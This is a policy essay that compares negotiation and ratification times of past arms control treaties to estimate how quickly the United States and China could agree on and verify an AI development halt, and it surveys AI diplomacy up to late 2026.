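The Chemical Weapons Convention took longest. Its talks moved "in fits and starts", according to the OPCW (2020), which carries out the convention, and the breakthroughs came with political change. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group in 1980 but waited four years before asking it to work out the contents of a ban. In April 1984, George Bush, then US vice-president, presented a draft with systematic on-site inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* notes that the Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, yet it became the basis of the text that negotiators updated every year until they finished. A draft can therefore be useful years before the other side is ready to discuss it seriously, so the AI treaties people are drafting now may prove useful even though no government has asked for them.

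Political conditions for the chemical weapons talks improved in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of compulsory short-notice inspections in 1987. Chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war also made the talks more urgent, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons*. The negotiations still took another five years.

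Negotiators spent much of that time on inspection. Ordinary factories handle many of the chemicals used to make weapons, so a serious ban meant sending foreign inspectors into private plants that had trade secrets to protect. The dispute lasted until the final weeks of the talks. In August 1992 the chairman gave all 39 member countries a compromise text to accept or reject as a whole. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that China and Pakistan, among others, had wanted weaker language because they feared overly intrusive inspection of their chemical industries.

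Counting from when the main parties seem to have wanted a deal, the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eleven days to negotiate, the INF Treaty about nine months (from the American draft of March 1987), START I 3.6 years (from the signing of the INF Treaty), and the Chemical Weapons Convention about five years (from the Soviet shift on inspections). These estimates are rough because nobody can date political will precisely. The order makes sense, since the quickest treaty had no inspections, while the slowest sent inspectors into civilian industry in dozens of countries.

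### Talks that produced no treaty

A table of signed treaties makes arms control look quicker and more reliable than it is, because it leaves out the talks that failed.

The earliest nuclear example is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which didn't yet have a bomb, wanted the existing ones banned and destroyed first. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

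Talks on a treaty to end production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons have hardly begun. The Geneva disarmament conference agreed on a mandate for them in 1995, and negotiators met for a few weeks in 1998. The conference acts only by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Pakistan, which worries that a freeze would lock in India's larger stocks, has been the main country blocking the talks since 2009.

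The Biological Weapons Convention came into force without any means of checking compliance, and from 1995 to 2001 its members tried to add one. They had a draft of about 200 pages when the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. For AI, this may be the most worrying of these precedents, because it involved a widely used civilian technology and a valuable private industry, and six years of detailed work produced no agreement.

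Adding those three failures to the nine successes, and treating them as talks that never end, raises the median time to signature from 4.8 years to about 6.2. Adding three more failures would raise it to 9.1. Candidates include the attempts between the world wars to limit armies and air forces, an American proposal of 1964 to freeze long-range nuclear forces, and the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. Neither list is a random sample, so 9.1 years isn't a good estimate, but the increase shows how much the usual figures depend on counting only signed treaties.

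Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for such failures. In their model, one state might arm in secret and its rival wants to check. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no deal is possible. If monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the model predicts a deal however tempting it was to cheat.

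At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the great powers took less than three months to agree on limits for battleships. They needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies and newspapers could count them. Attempts between the wars to limit armies and air forces failed. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so France insisted on inspectors, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

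Under this theory, treaties are sometimes delayed until there is a better way to verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed because satellites had by then made it possible to count missile silos from above. An early start could shorten this kind of delay, since engineers can work on monitoring before governments are willing to negotiate.

However, NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* says that the Soviet Union refused the 1964 freeze because the United States had more weapons at the time. By 1972 the Soviet Union had largely caught up and both sides had good satellites, so the episode can't show which change mattered more. If the imbalance mattered more, China could object to an AI halt for the same reason, since it would freeze an American lead. The Soviet Union turned down offers from a leading America in both 1946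 and 1964. Better monitoring wouldn't remove that objection. China would have to believe that the next step in AI was dangerous enough to justify giving up the chance to catch up.

### Does a shared aim make talks faster?

Some advocates want AI treaty talks to start from a shared aim and leave the details for later. They cite the pandemic agreement as an example of what happens without such an aim. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate it after the failures of the COVID-19 response. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, others wanted stronger health systems or more reliable supply chains, and they never settled on what the agreement was for. The advocates consider the result mostly generic, with few real commitments. They argue that the common goal of avoiding nuclear war guided nuclear negotiators through one treaty after another. Ensuring that nobody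 builds superintelligence until it is safe could, in their view, be an equally clear goal for an AI treaty.

WHO members adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025 after about three and a half years, leaving an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs for later. That is quicker than the median arms control treaty in the table. The lack of a common aim seems to have weakened the agreement more than it delayed the negotiations. Countries can finish fairly quickly if they are willing to sign something vague.

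A shared aim is not enough either. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on who should disarm first or who should inspect whom. The advocates acknowledge this case. A clear goal probably keeps negotiators from drifting into other causes, but the Baruch Plan failed on the kind of detail that the advocates propose to settle later.

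### What carries over to AI

The table's four agreements between Washington and Moscow took a median of 4.3 years to reach signature, against 4.8 for the other five arms control treaties. This small difference gives little support to the most common reason for expecting faster talks on AI, which is that few countries matter at the start. On that view, two governments could agree on the core of Scher and colleagues' draft and then bring in the rest. Nine cases are too few to rule out a real advantage for two-party talks, but two rivals can clearly get stuck for a long time even when no other country is involved.

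The concentration of the chip industry is more promising. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, and governments agreed on the protocol in under ten months, after spending several years on a looser framework convention. AI chips come from even fewer places. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that most are made in Taiwan, which is convenient but also a diplomatic problem because Taiwan's status is disputed. It suggests copying the three-way agreement with the United States under which Taiwan, though outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

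Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so a limit on building new ones might need little inspection. It is much harder to see what the chips inside are doing. A halt that allows existing models to keep running has to distinguish that use from forbidden training, and in that respect AI is closer to the aircraft factories of the 1930s.

Commercial interests would probably make talks on AI slower. Chemical companies could give up making weapons and keep nearly all their other business, and the makers of ozone-damaging chemicals could sell substitutes. An AI company whose plans depend on ever more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell. It would also have trade secrets at stake in any inspection of its code and data centres, as the biotechnology companies did in 2001.

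Arms control is also harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Political scientists who compared two dozen weapons technologies found that arms control nearly always failed when the military version was hard to tell from the civilian one and the technology was widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. They put AI in that group and expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

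A halt partly avoids this problem because it would ban the most capable new models whoever built them and for whatever purpose, so inspectors wouldn't need to work out whether a training run was military. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option in a footnote. After the First World War, the great powers could in principle have limited mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have been much easier to check, but it would have meant giving up cars and lorries. A halt would require a smaller sacrifice, since people would keep the AI they already have, but governments would still give up any safe benefits the next models might have brought.

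The more the parties to a treaty think a cheat could gain, the more closely they have to monitor each other. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must be tighter when secret work can succeed quickly and would change the balance of power more. For example, they say a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of one hundred, because a few hidden bombs would matter much more under a ban. A government that expected to control a superintelligence would have a lot to gain by building one secretly, so its rivals would demand strict inspections. If both sides were convinced that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, neither would have much reason to cheat, and they might accept looser inspections and finish negotiating sooner.

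If the United States and China both wanted a halt, a reasonable guess is that they would need one to five years to negotiate something like Scher and colleagues' draft. The INF Treaty's nine months seem too optimistic for a first agreement that covers civilian industry, and the chemical weapons talks suggest that difficult inspections can prolong negotiations. A short text with few checks could take only weeks. These estimates exclude the time the two governments would take to want a halt, for which past treaties give no useful upper limit.

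## Ratification, entry into force and faster ways to bind states

A signed treaty usually doesn't bind states until they have ratified it and it has entered into force. For the nine arms control agreements compared above, this stage took a median of 20 months, so it is normally a smaller part of the lead time than negotiation. An agreement that took the median 6.6 years from first talks to entry into force would be too late 37% of the time, compared with 28% for one that took effect on signature, assuming the constant yearly chance of arrival and the ten-year median used earlier. The time from signature to entry into force varies widely, from two months for the Limited Test Ban Treaty to thirty years so far for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

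### After the signing ceremony

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), ratification is an act between states, but a country's constitution usually requires domestic approval first.

In the United States, a treaty needs the Senate's consent before the president can ratify it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which passes if two-thirds of those present support it. With all 100 present, 34 can block a treaty. The Council for Livable World's *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010) points out that the president then ratifies the treaty by signing and depositing an instrument of ratification. The president can still decide not to ratify after the Senate consents. Senators can also attach conditions to their consent. If a condition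 changes what the other side agreed to, the other side has to accept it or reopen the talks.

In China, the State Council (the cabinet) submits important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which decides by majority vote. The committee has about 170 members and normally meets every two months, so it can act quickly on a treaty that the leadership wants. It can also put off a decision indefinitely. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and the committee still hasn't approved it.

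Some treaties also need new domestic laws. The US government can order its own army to scrap missiles, but it generally needs a statute to enforce a treaty that restricts private companies. Scher and colleagues cite the law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies as a precedent for regulating AI companies, but Congress did not pass that law until October 1998, 18 months after the convention entered into force. An AI halt would face the same problem, because companies own most of the chips and nearly all of the leading American models.

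### The clause that sets the wait

Most treaties specify how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty takes effect. This requirement explains much of the variation in waiting times.

| Agreement | Who had to consent | Months from signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 3 named states | 2 |
| SALT I | 2 named states | 4 |
| INF Treaty | 2 named states | 6 |
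| New START | 2 named states | 10 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and any 40 others | 20 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 named states and any 19 others | 35 |
| START I | 2 named states, then 5 | 40 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 51 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

START I was slow to take effect because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, had to join too, and Russia wouldn't let the treaty take effect until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other agreements that needed only two or three governments all took effect within a year.

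The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty shows how badly such a clause can go wrong. To cover every state that had nuclear weapons or might build them, its negotiators required ratification by all 44 members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifies. This gave each of them a veto, including India, which had announced before the UN adopted the text that it would not sign.

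In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) counted 179 ratifications by September 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing: those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt.

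A clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required any 65 ratifications, would have brought the test ban into force by the end of 2001. But the ban would have bound only the states that had ratified it, which did not include the United States, China or India. Requiring a number of ratifications lets willing governments go ahead but may leave out the states that matter, while naming the states that must ratify gives each of them a veto. If each named state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the treaty would enter into force 90% of the time with two named states, 77% with five and 10% with 44.

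Requiring a set number of ratifications can also put pressure on states that hang back. After Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, states knew that it would take effect on 29 April 1997 and that latecomers would miss the start of the new inspection body's work. The US Senate gave its consent five days before that date, and China deposited its ratification the day after the Senate voted.

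### Restraint without ratification

Most of the restraint that the test ban's supporters wanted has happened even though the treaty is not in force. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests after 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past thirty years, according to the head of the test ban organisation (CTBTO), quoted in The Korea Times. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of sensors, but bringing the treaty into force was still a central priority in 2025 (CTBTO, 2026). It can't send inspectors to a suspicious site, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. The restraint is also easy to abandon, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

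SALT II is a similar case. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, which never took place. Each government nevertheless said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he kept to its main limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them after accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

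The two sides partly observed the treaty for more than seven years, although it never took effect. Their observance was partial because the Soviet Union kept to its existing total of about 2,500 launchers and bombers but never made the cuts to 2,250 that ratification would have required. Each side could see most of what it needed to by satellite, so neither had to wait for legal permission to begin checking.

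New START did depend on ratification. The Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than required, after Barack Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. Russia's parliament approved it in January, and the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification on 5 February 2011, 14 months after START I had expired. The two presidents had promised to keep to the spirit of START I in the meantime, and neither side seems to have taken advantage of the gap, but neither could inspect the other's missile bases until the new treaty was in force.

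SALT II and New START suggest that ratification delays matter most when a treaty relies on inspectors. An AI halt like the one Scher and colleagues describe would rely heavily on inspectors, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

### What MIRI's draft leaves open

None of the fifteen articles in Scher and colleagues' draft covers ratification or entry into force, and the earlier version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has no article on them either. The later draft gives each party 120 days from entry into force to gather its large chip clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, but it doesn't specify which states must consent before those 120 days begin. Both versions are illustrative, and real negotiators would certainly add such an article.

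If a treaty doesn't say when it takes effect, and its negotiators haven't agreed on this in some other way, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention provides that it takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented. A treaty negotiated by the United States and China alone would then need only their two ratifications, which is about as quick as a treaty can be. One negotiated at a conference of fifty countries would need all fifty, a harder condition to meet than the test ban treaty's. Scher and colleagues begin with a council of two, which suggests an entry-into-force clause that names the United States and China and lets others join later.

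The gap between signature and entry into force would be a particular problem for this draft. The draft would let people keep using any model that existed when the agreement took effect, so companies would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs during the gap. Under START I's timetable, they would have had more than three years to do so. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention offers some protection, since it forbids a state that has signed a treaty to defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. But a government could argue that a training run that was still legal did not defeat that purpose.

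The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the rules easy to change later. An amendment takes effect as soon as all members of the Executive Council agree, and at first the only members are the United States and China. The head of the technical body can lower a training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The earlier version on the book's website generally required every party to accept an amendment, although one that the council recommended would pass if nobody objected within 90 days. The newer procedure suits a technology that changes every few months, but it might make the original agreement harder to get through the Senate, since senators would be consenting to future amendments they would never vote on.

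### Quicker instruments

Governments have several ways to avoid the wait. American presidents make most international agreements without seeking the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* calls these executive agreements and distinguishes them from the treaties that presidents send to the Senate. That distinction is a matter of American law. Under the Vienna Convention, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty whatever its name, so an executive agreement can bind the United States internationally just as firmly as one the Senate approved. The United States and China joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement together in September 2016. China joined after a vote of its legislature's Standing Committee, and Obama joined for the United States on his own authority.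 The agreement entered into force two months later.

Presidents have less freedom over weapons, because a 1961 law bars them from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with the approval of Congress. Richard Nixon therefore submitted the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles to both houses of Congress, where it needed only simple majorities, and they approved it within about four months. It is unsettled whether a cap on AI training counts as a limit on armaments. An executive agreement also would not, by itself, give a president new powers over private companies.

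States can also agree to provisional application, which means applying a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the states agree to it in some other way. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, says in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) that provisional application is legally binding unless the states agree otherwise, and that it can begin on signature. States can choose to apply only some provisions, including those that set up monitoring. The commission says that provisional application can be useful when a matter is urgent or when states want to build trust before a treaty enters into force, though the guide creates no presumption in favour of using it. The commission also warns that it does not let states bypass domestic procedures. A state can normally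 end provisional application just by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty.

Governments can also make a political commitment instead of a legally binding one, either jointly or by announcing what they will do and inviting the other side to do the same. The table lists seven cases of quick restraint and gives the time from the announcement or agreement until restraint or inspection began.

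| Case | Form | Time to effect | Checks | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Parallel announcements | 10 weeks | None agreed | Soviet Union resumed testing after 34 months |
| US and Soviet nuclear cuts, 1991 | Parallel announcements | Days | None | No formal end; US later said Russia hadn't finished |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, 1992 | Provisional application | 1 week | Inspections and exchanges of data | Treaty entered into force 4 months later |
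| US–North Korea Agreed Framework, 1994 | Political commitment | About 1 month | International inspectors at the frozen site | Collapsed after 8 years |
| Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | Provisional application | 17 days | International inspectors | Syria became a full party within a month but hid part of its programme |
| Interim Iran deal, 2013 | Political commitment | 8 weeks | International inspectors, with daily access to key sites | Final deal replaced it after 2 years |
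| Final Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | 6 months | The most intrusive inspections of the seven | US left in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |

### Does the long lead time belong only to treaties?

These cases support a serious objection to the lead-time argument. If restraint can begin within weeks, a halt does not have to wait the years that a formal treaty takes. The American and Chinese leaders could announce a stop to large training runs, and lawyers could write the treaty while the stop was in effect. On this view, governments do not need to begin a decade ahead. They can wait for a real warning and then move fast, as they did in 1958, 1991 and 2013.

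Defenders of the lead-time argument can reply that quick deals are fragile, often lack verification, and usually rest on years of earlier work. The test moratorium supports most of this. In August 1958 Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same, and by early November both countries and Britain had stopped. They had no agreed way to check one another, although each could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from a distance. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it set off the first bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made, so it had clearly been preparing during the moratorium. The unverified halt therefore favoured the Soviet Union, since the United States resumed small underground tests within two weeks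 but needed until the following April to begin a series in the atmosphere.

The 1991 nuclear cuts fit the reply much less well. On 27 September George Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bush's officials had put the plan together in about three weeks, and the two countries had never held serious negotiations on these weapons. Thousands of warheads left service, and most of the cuts have lasted for 35 years without a treaty or any inspections.

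This was possible because both leaders wanted to get rid of the weapons. The American ones were meant to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe that nobody expected any more, and Gorbachev was worried about losing control of warheads scattered across a collapsing country. Each leader would probably have gained from his own cuts even if the other had cheated. A government that still thinks it can win by building superintelligence lacks that incentive to stop. If both governments came to believe that superintelligence would kill them, the parallel with 1991 would be closer, because each would want to stop its own projects whatever the other did.

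In the five cases with inspections, an agreement could take effect quickly because somebody had already done the slow work. Syria is the clearest example. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, and under threat of American air strikes, the Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared that it would apply the treaty at once. The International Law Commission notes that the convention has no provision for this, but neither the other parties nor the inspection body objected. Inspectors arrived on 1 October. They could arrive so soon because the convention and a trained inspection body already existed. The convention had taken more than twelve years to negotiate and four more to enter into force, and its inspectors had 16 years of practice.

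The European treaty on conventional forces was similar. Its members agreed in July 1992 to apply the whole treaty provisionally from a week later, which saved them about four months. But they had signed it in November 1990, after 20 months of negotiation, and had used the time since to train inspection teams and prepare their lists of tanks and aircraft.

The interim Iran deal is the best model for a quick first step towards an AI halt, because it restrained Iran's nuclear programme while diplomats negotiated a longer-lasting agreement. Iran and six world powers reached the deal on 24 November 2013, and it took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, got rid of its stock of more highly enriched material and installed no more centrifuges, in return for limited relief from sanctions. It could still enrich uranium up to 5%, much as an AI halt would let people keep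 using existing models. The deal was meant to last six months, but the parties kept extending it until the final agreement took effect in January 2016.

The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran took effect eight weeks after it was agreed, at the end of a long process. European governments had opened talks with Iran in 2003, American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman since 2012, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting Iranian nuclear sites for decades. An equivalent AI deal would have no experienced inspectorate.

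North Korea shows the limits of borrowing inspectors to watch a known site. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium reactor within about a month, and inspectors stayed at the site for eight years to confirm the freeze. The arrangement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The freeze still delayed its plutonium production by eight years. The equivalent failure for AI would be a halt that covered the big known data centres while development continued at a hidden one or through a better algorithm.

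So only two of the seven quick deals went unchecked, and nearly all of them rested on earlier work. Fragility is harder to judge, because formal treaties break down too. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump took it out of the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Ratification makes a treaty much slower to join but not much harder to leave. The main protection it adds is a longer notice period. The Soviet Union gave about two days' notice before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. A party to the test ban treaty would have to give six months' notice and explain its reasons, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026), and the notice period would be twelve months under Scher and colleagues'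 draft.

The objection is therefore right about the law. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted a halt, ratification wouldn't have to delay them for long, because they could apply the agreement provisionally or begin with parallel announcements. The 44 states in the test ban treaty are the wrong example to use when arguing for an early start. But governments would still need time to build a way of checking each other, and lead time, as the argument uses the term, lasts until they can. A quick halt would only reduce the danger while they built it.

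An informal stop could still greatly reduce the chance that an agreement comes too late. For the six-year agreement from the earlier examples, that chance is 34% if the median arrival date is ten years away. If an informal stop begins after one year and holds until the agreement is ready, the chance falls to 6.7%. If the stop instead collapses after 34 months, as the test moratorium did, and development resumes at its old pace, the chance is about 20%. With a median of two years, the chance is 87.5% with no informal stop, 29% with one that holds and 67% with one that collapses. These figures assume that nobody cheats during the stop and that developers don't catch up afterwards. The Soviet tests of 1961 are a reason to doubt both assumptions.

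How well an informal stop held would depend partly on what it covered. A promise to build no more very large data centres would resemble SALT II, since states could check much of it by satellite from the first day. If states instead promised not to train more capable models in existing data centres, the stop would be closer to the test moratorium but harder to check, because training runs don't produce seismic waves or fallout.

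## How fast governments have moved on AI

Governments have been negotiating about AI since 2019. They have produced a human rights treaty, several declarations, a dialogue between the United States and China, and two understandings that humans should keep control of weapons. None of these limits how capable a model anyone may train. They are still evidence about lead times, because they show how quickly governments agree on AI when they want to and how little they have wanted to agree on so far.

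| Step between governments | Proposed or begun | Agreed | What it requires | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Sep 2019 | Opened for signature Sep 2024 | Parties protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | Parties report on themselves |
| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Humans decide whether to use them | None |
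| US–China AI dialogue | May 2026 | First met Sep 2026 | Officials exchange views | Nothing to check |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026, in principle | No published duty to report anything | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | A human takes part in major military decisions | None |
| Manchester Compact | Nov 2026 | Not yet | Still a proposal | Still a proposal |

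### The first five years

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Negotiators began work on the text in 2022, and the convention opened for signature in September 2024. The whole process took five years, about two and a half of them after formal talks began. The median for arms control treaties, also measured from the first formal talks, is 4.8 years.

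The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention the day it opened. China took no part in the talks. The convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, and a year after it opened it was still short of that number. It mostly leaves out research and development on unreleased systems, which is the activity a halt would stop, so ratifying it wouldn't bring a halt any closer. It also lets governments exempt national security.

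The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force in August 2024. It legally requires developers who offer the largest models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks, but it allows them to keep training larger ones.

Broader meetings produced less. In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

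American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second round before Joe Biden left office. The same month, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to promise that humans would always decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Six months is quick, but neither side gave up much, since there was little sign that either wanted to let a machine decide. Neither could inspect the other's command systems to check that it was keeping the promise.

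### Washington, September 2026

The talks had to start again under Donald Trump. South China Morning Post (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed the week before, during Trump's visit to China, to hold a formal AI dialogue. Officials held the first session four months later, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

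Xi then visited Washington, and the White House announced the results on 25 September. China's State Council confirmed them the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely. The two governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and set up a channel to communicate about incidents. Neither passage mentions slowing AI development.

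The American text calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't specifically about AI that outperforms humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials still say "AI".

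The incident channel is the most practical result, but the two governments have left most of it undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. By comparison, the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route and the equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line opened ten weeks later.

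Chinese negotiators apparently knew that they had left the hard part for later. They told 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very tight in September and that the specifics would come up in November. The account listed three topics:

- a shared way of grading risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government doesn't report one
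- a wider setting for the talks, with full Chinese participation and more countries heard

The reporting rules matter most for lead time because a duty to report within a set number of hours would be the first commitment in the US–China series that either country could catch the other breaking.

The dialogue has therefore met at least once, in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* put the next session on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. There seem to be no public reports of whether it took place.

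### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight weeks after the Washington summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

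The Chinese account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz, the foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it didn't mention any limit on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

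The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the nuclear one of 2024, which makes it harder to define. Unlike the use of a nuclear weapon, a "major military operation" could be almost anything, and a commander might approve a whole campaign once or confirm every strike. Both understandings also concern the *use* of AI, so a government could comply fully while training the most capable models it can. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead.

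### Companies, the UN and Britain

Four days after the Washington summit, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

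Under the accord, each signatory is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other people's systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The outside audits go further than any of the US–China steps, but the accord names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also sets no cap on training for an auditor to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further in one respect by promising not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

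The accord came a week after the UN General Assembly spent much of its opening on AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes the events in order. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day António Guterres, the outgoing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", meaning deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland asked for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common tests and disclose incidents better.

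UN discussions can go on for years without leading to treaty negotiations. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, at a UN conference in Geneva in 2014. In September 2026, at a New York forum that Aguirre's institute co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty on these weapons that November.

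Britain's plan is the newest. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain will seek agreement on it while chairing the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

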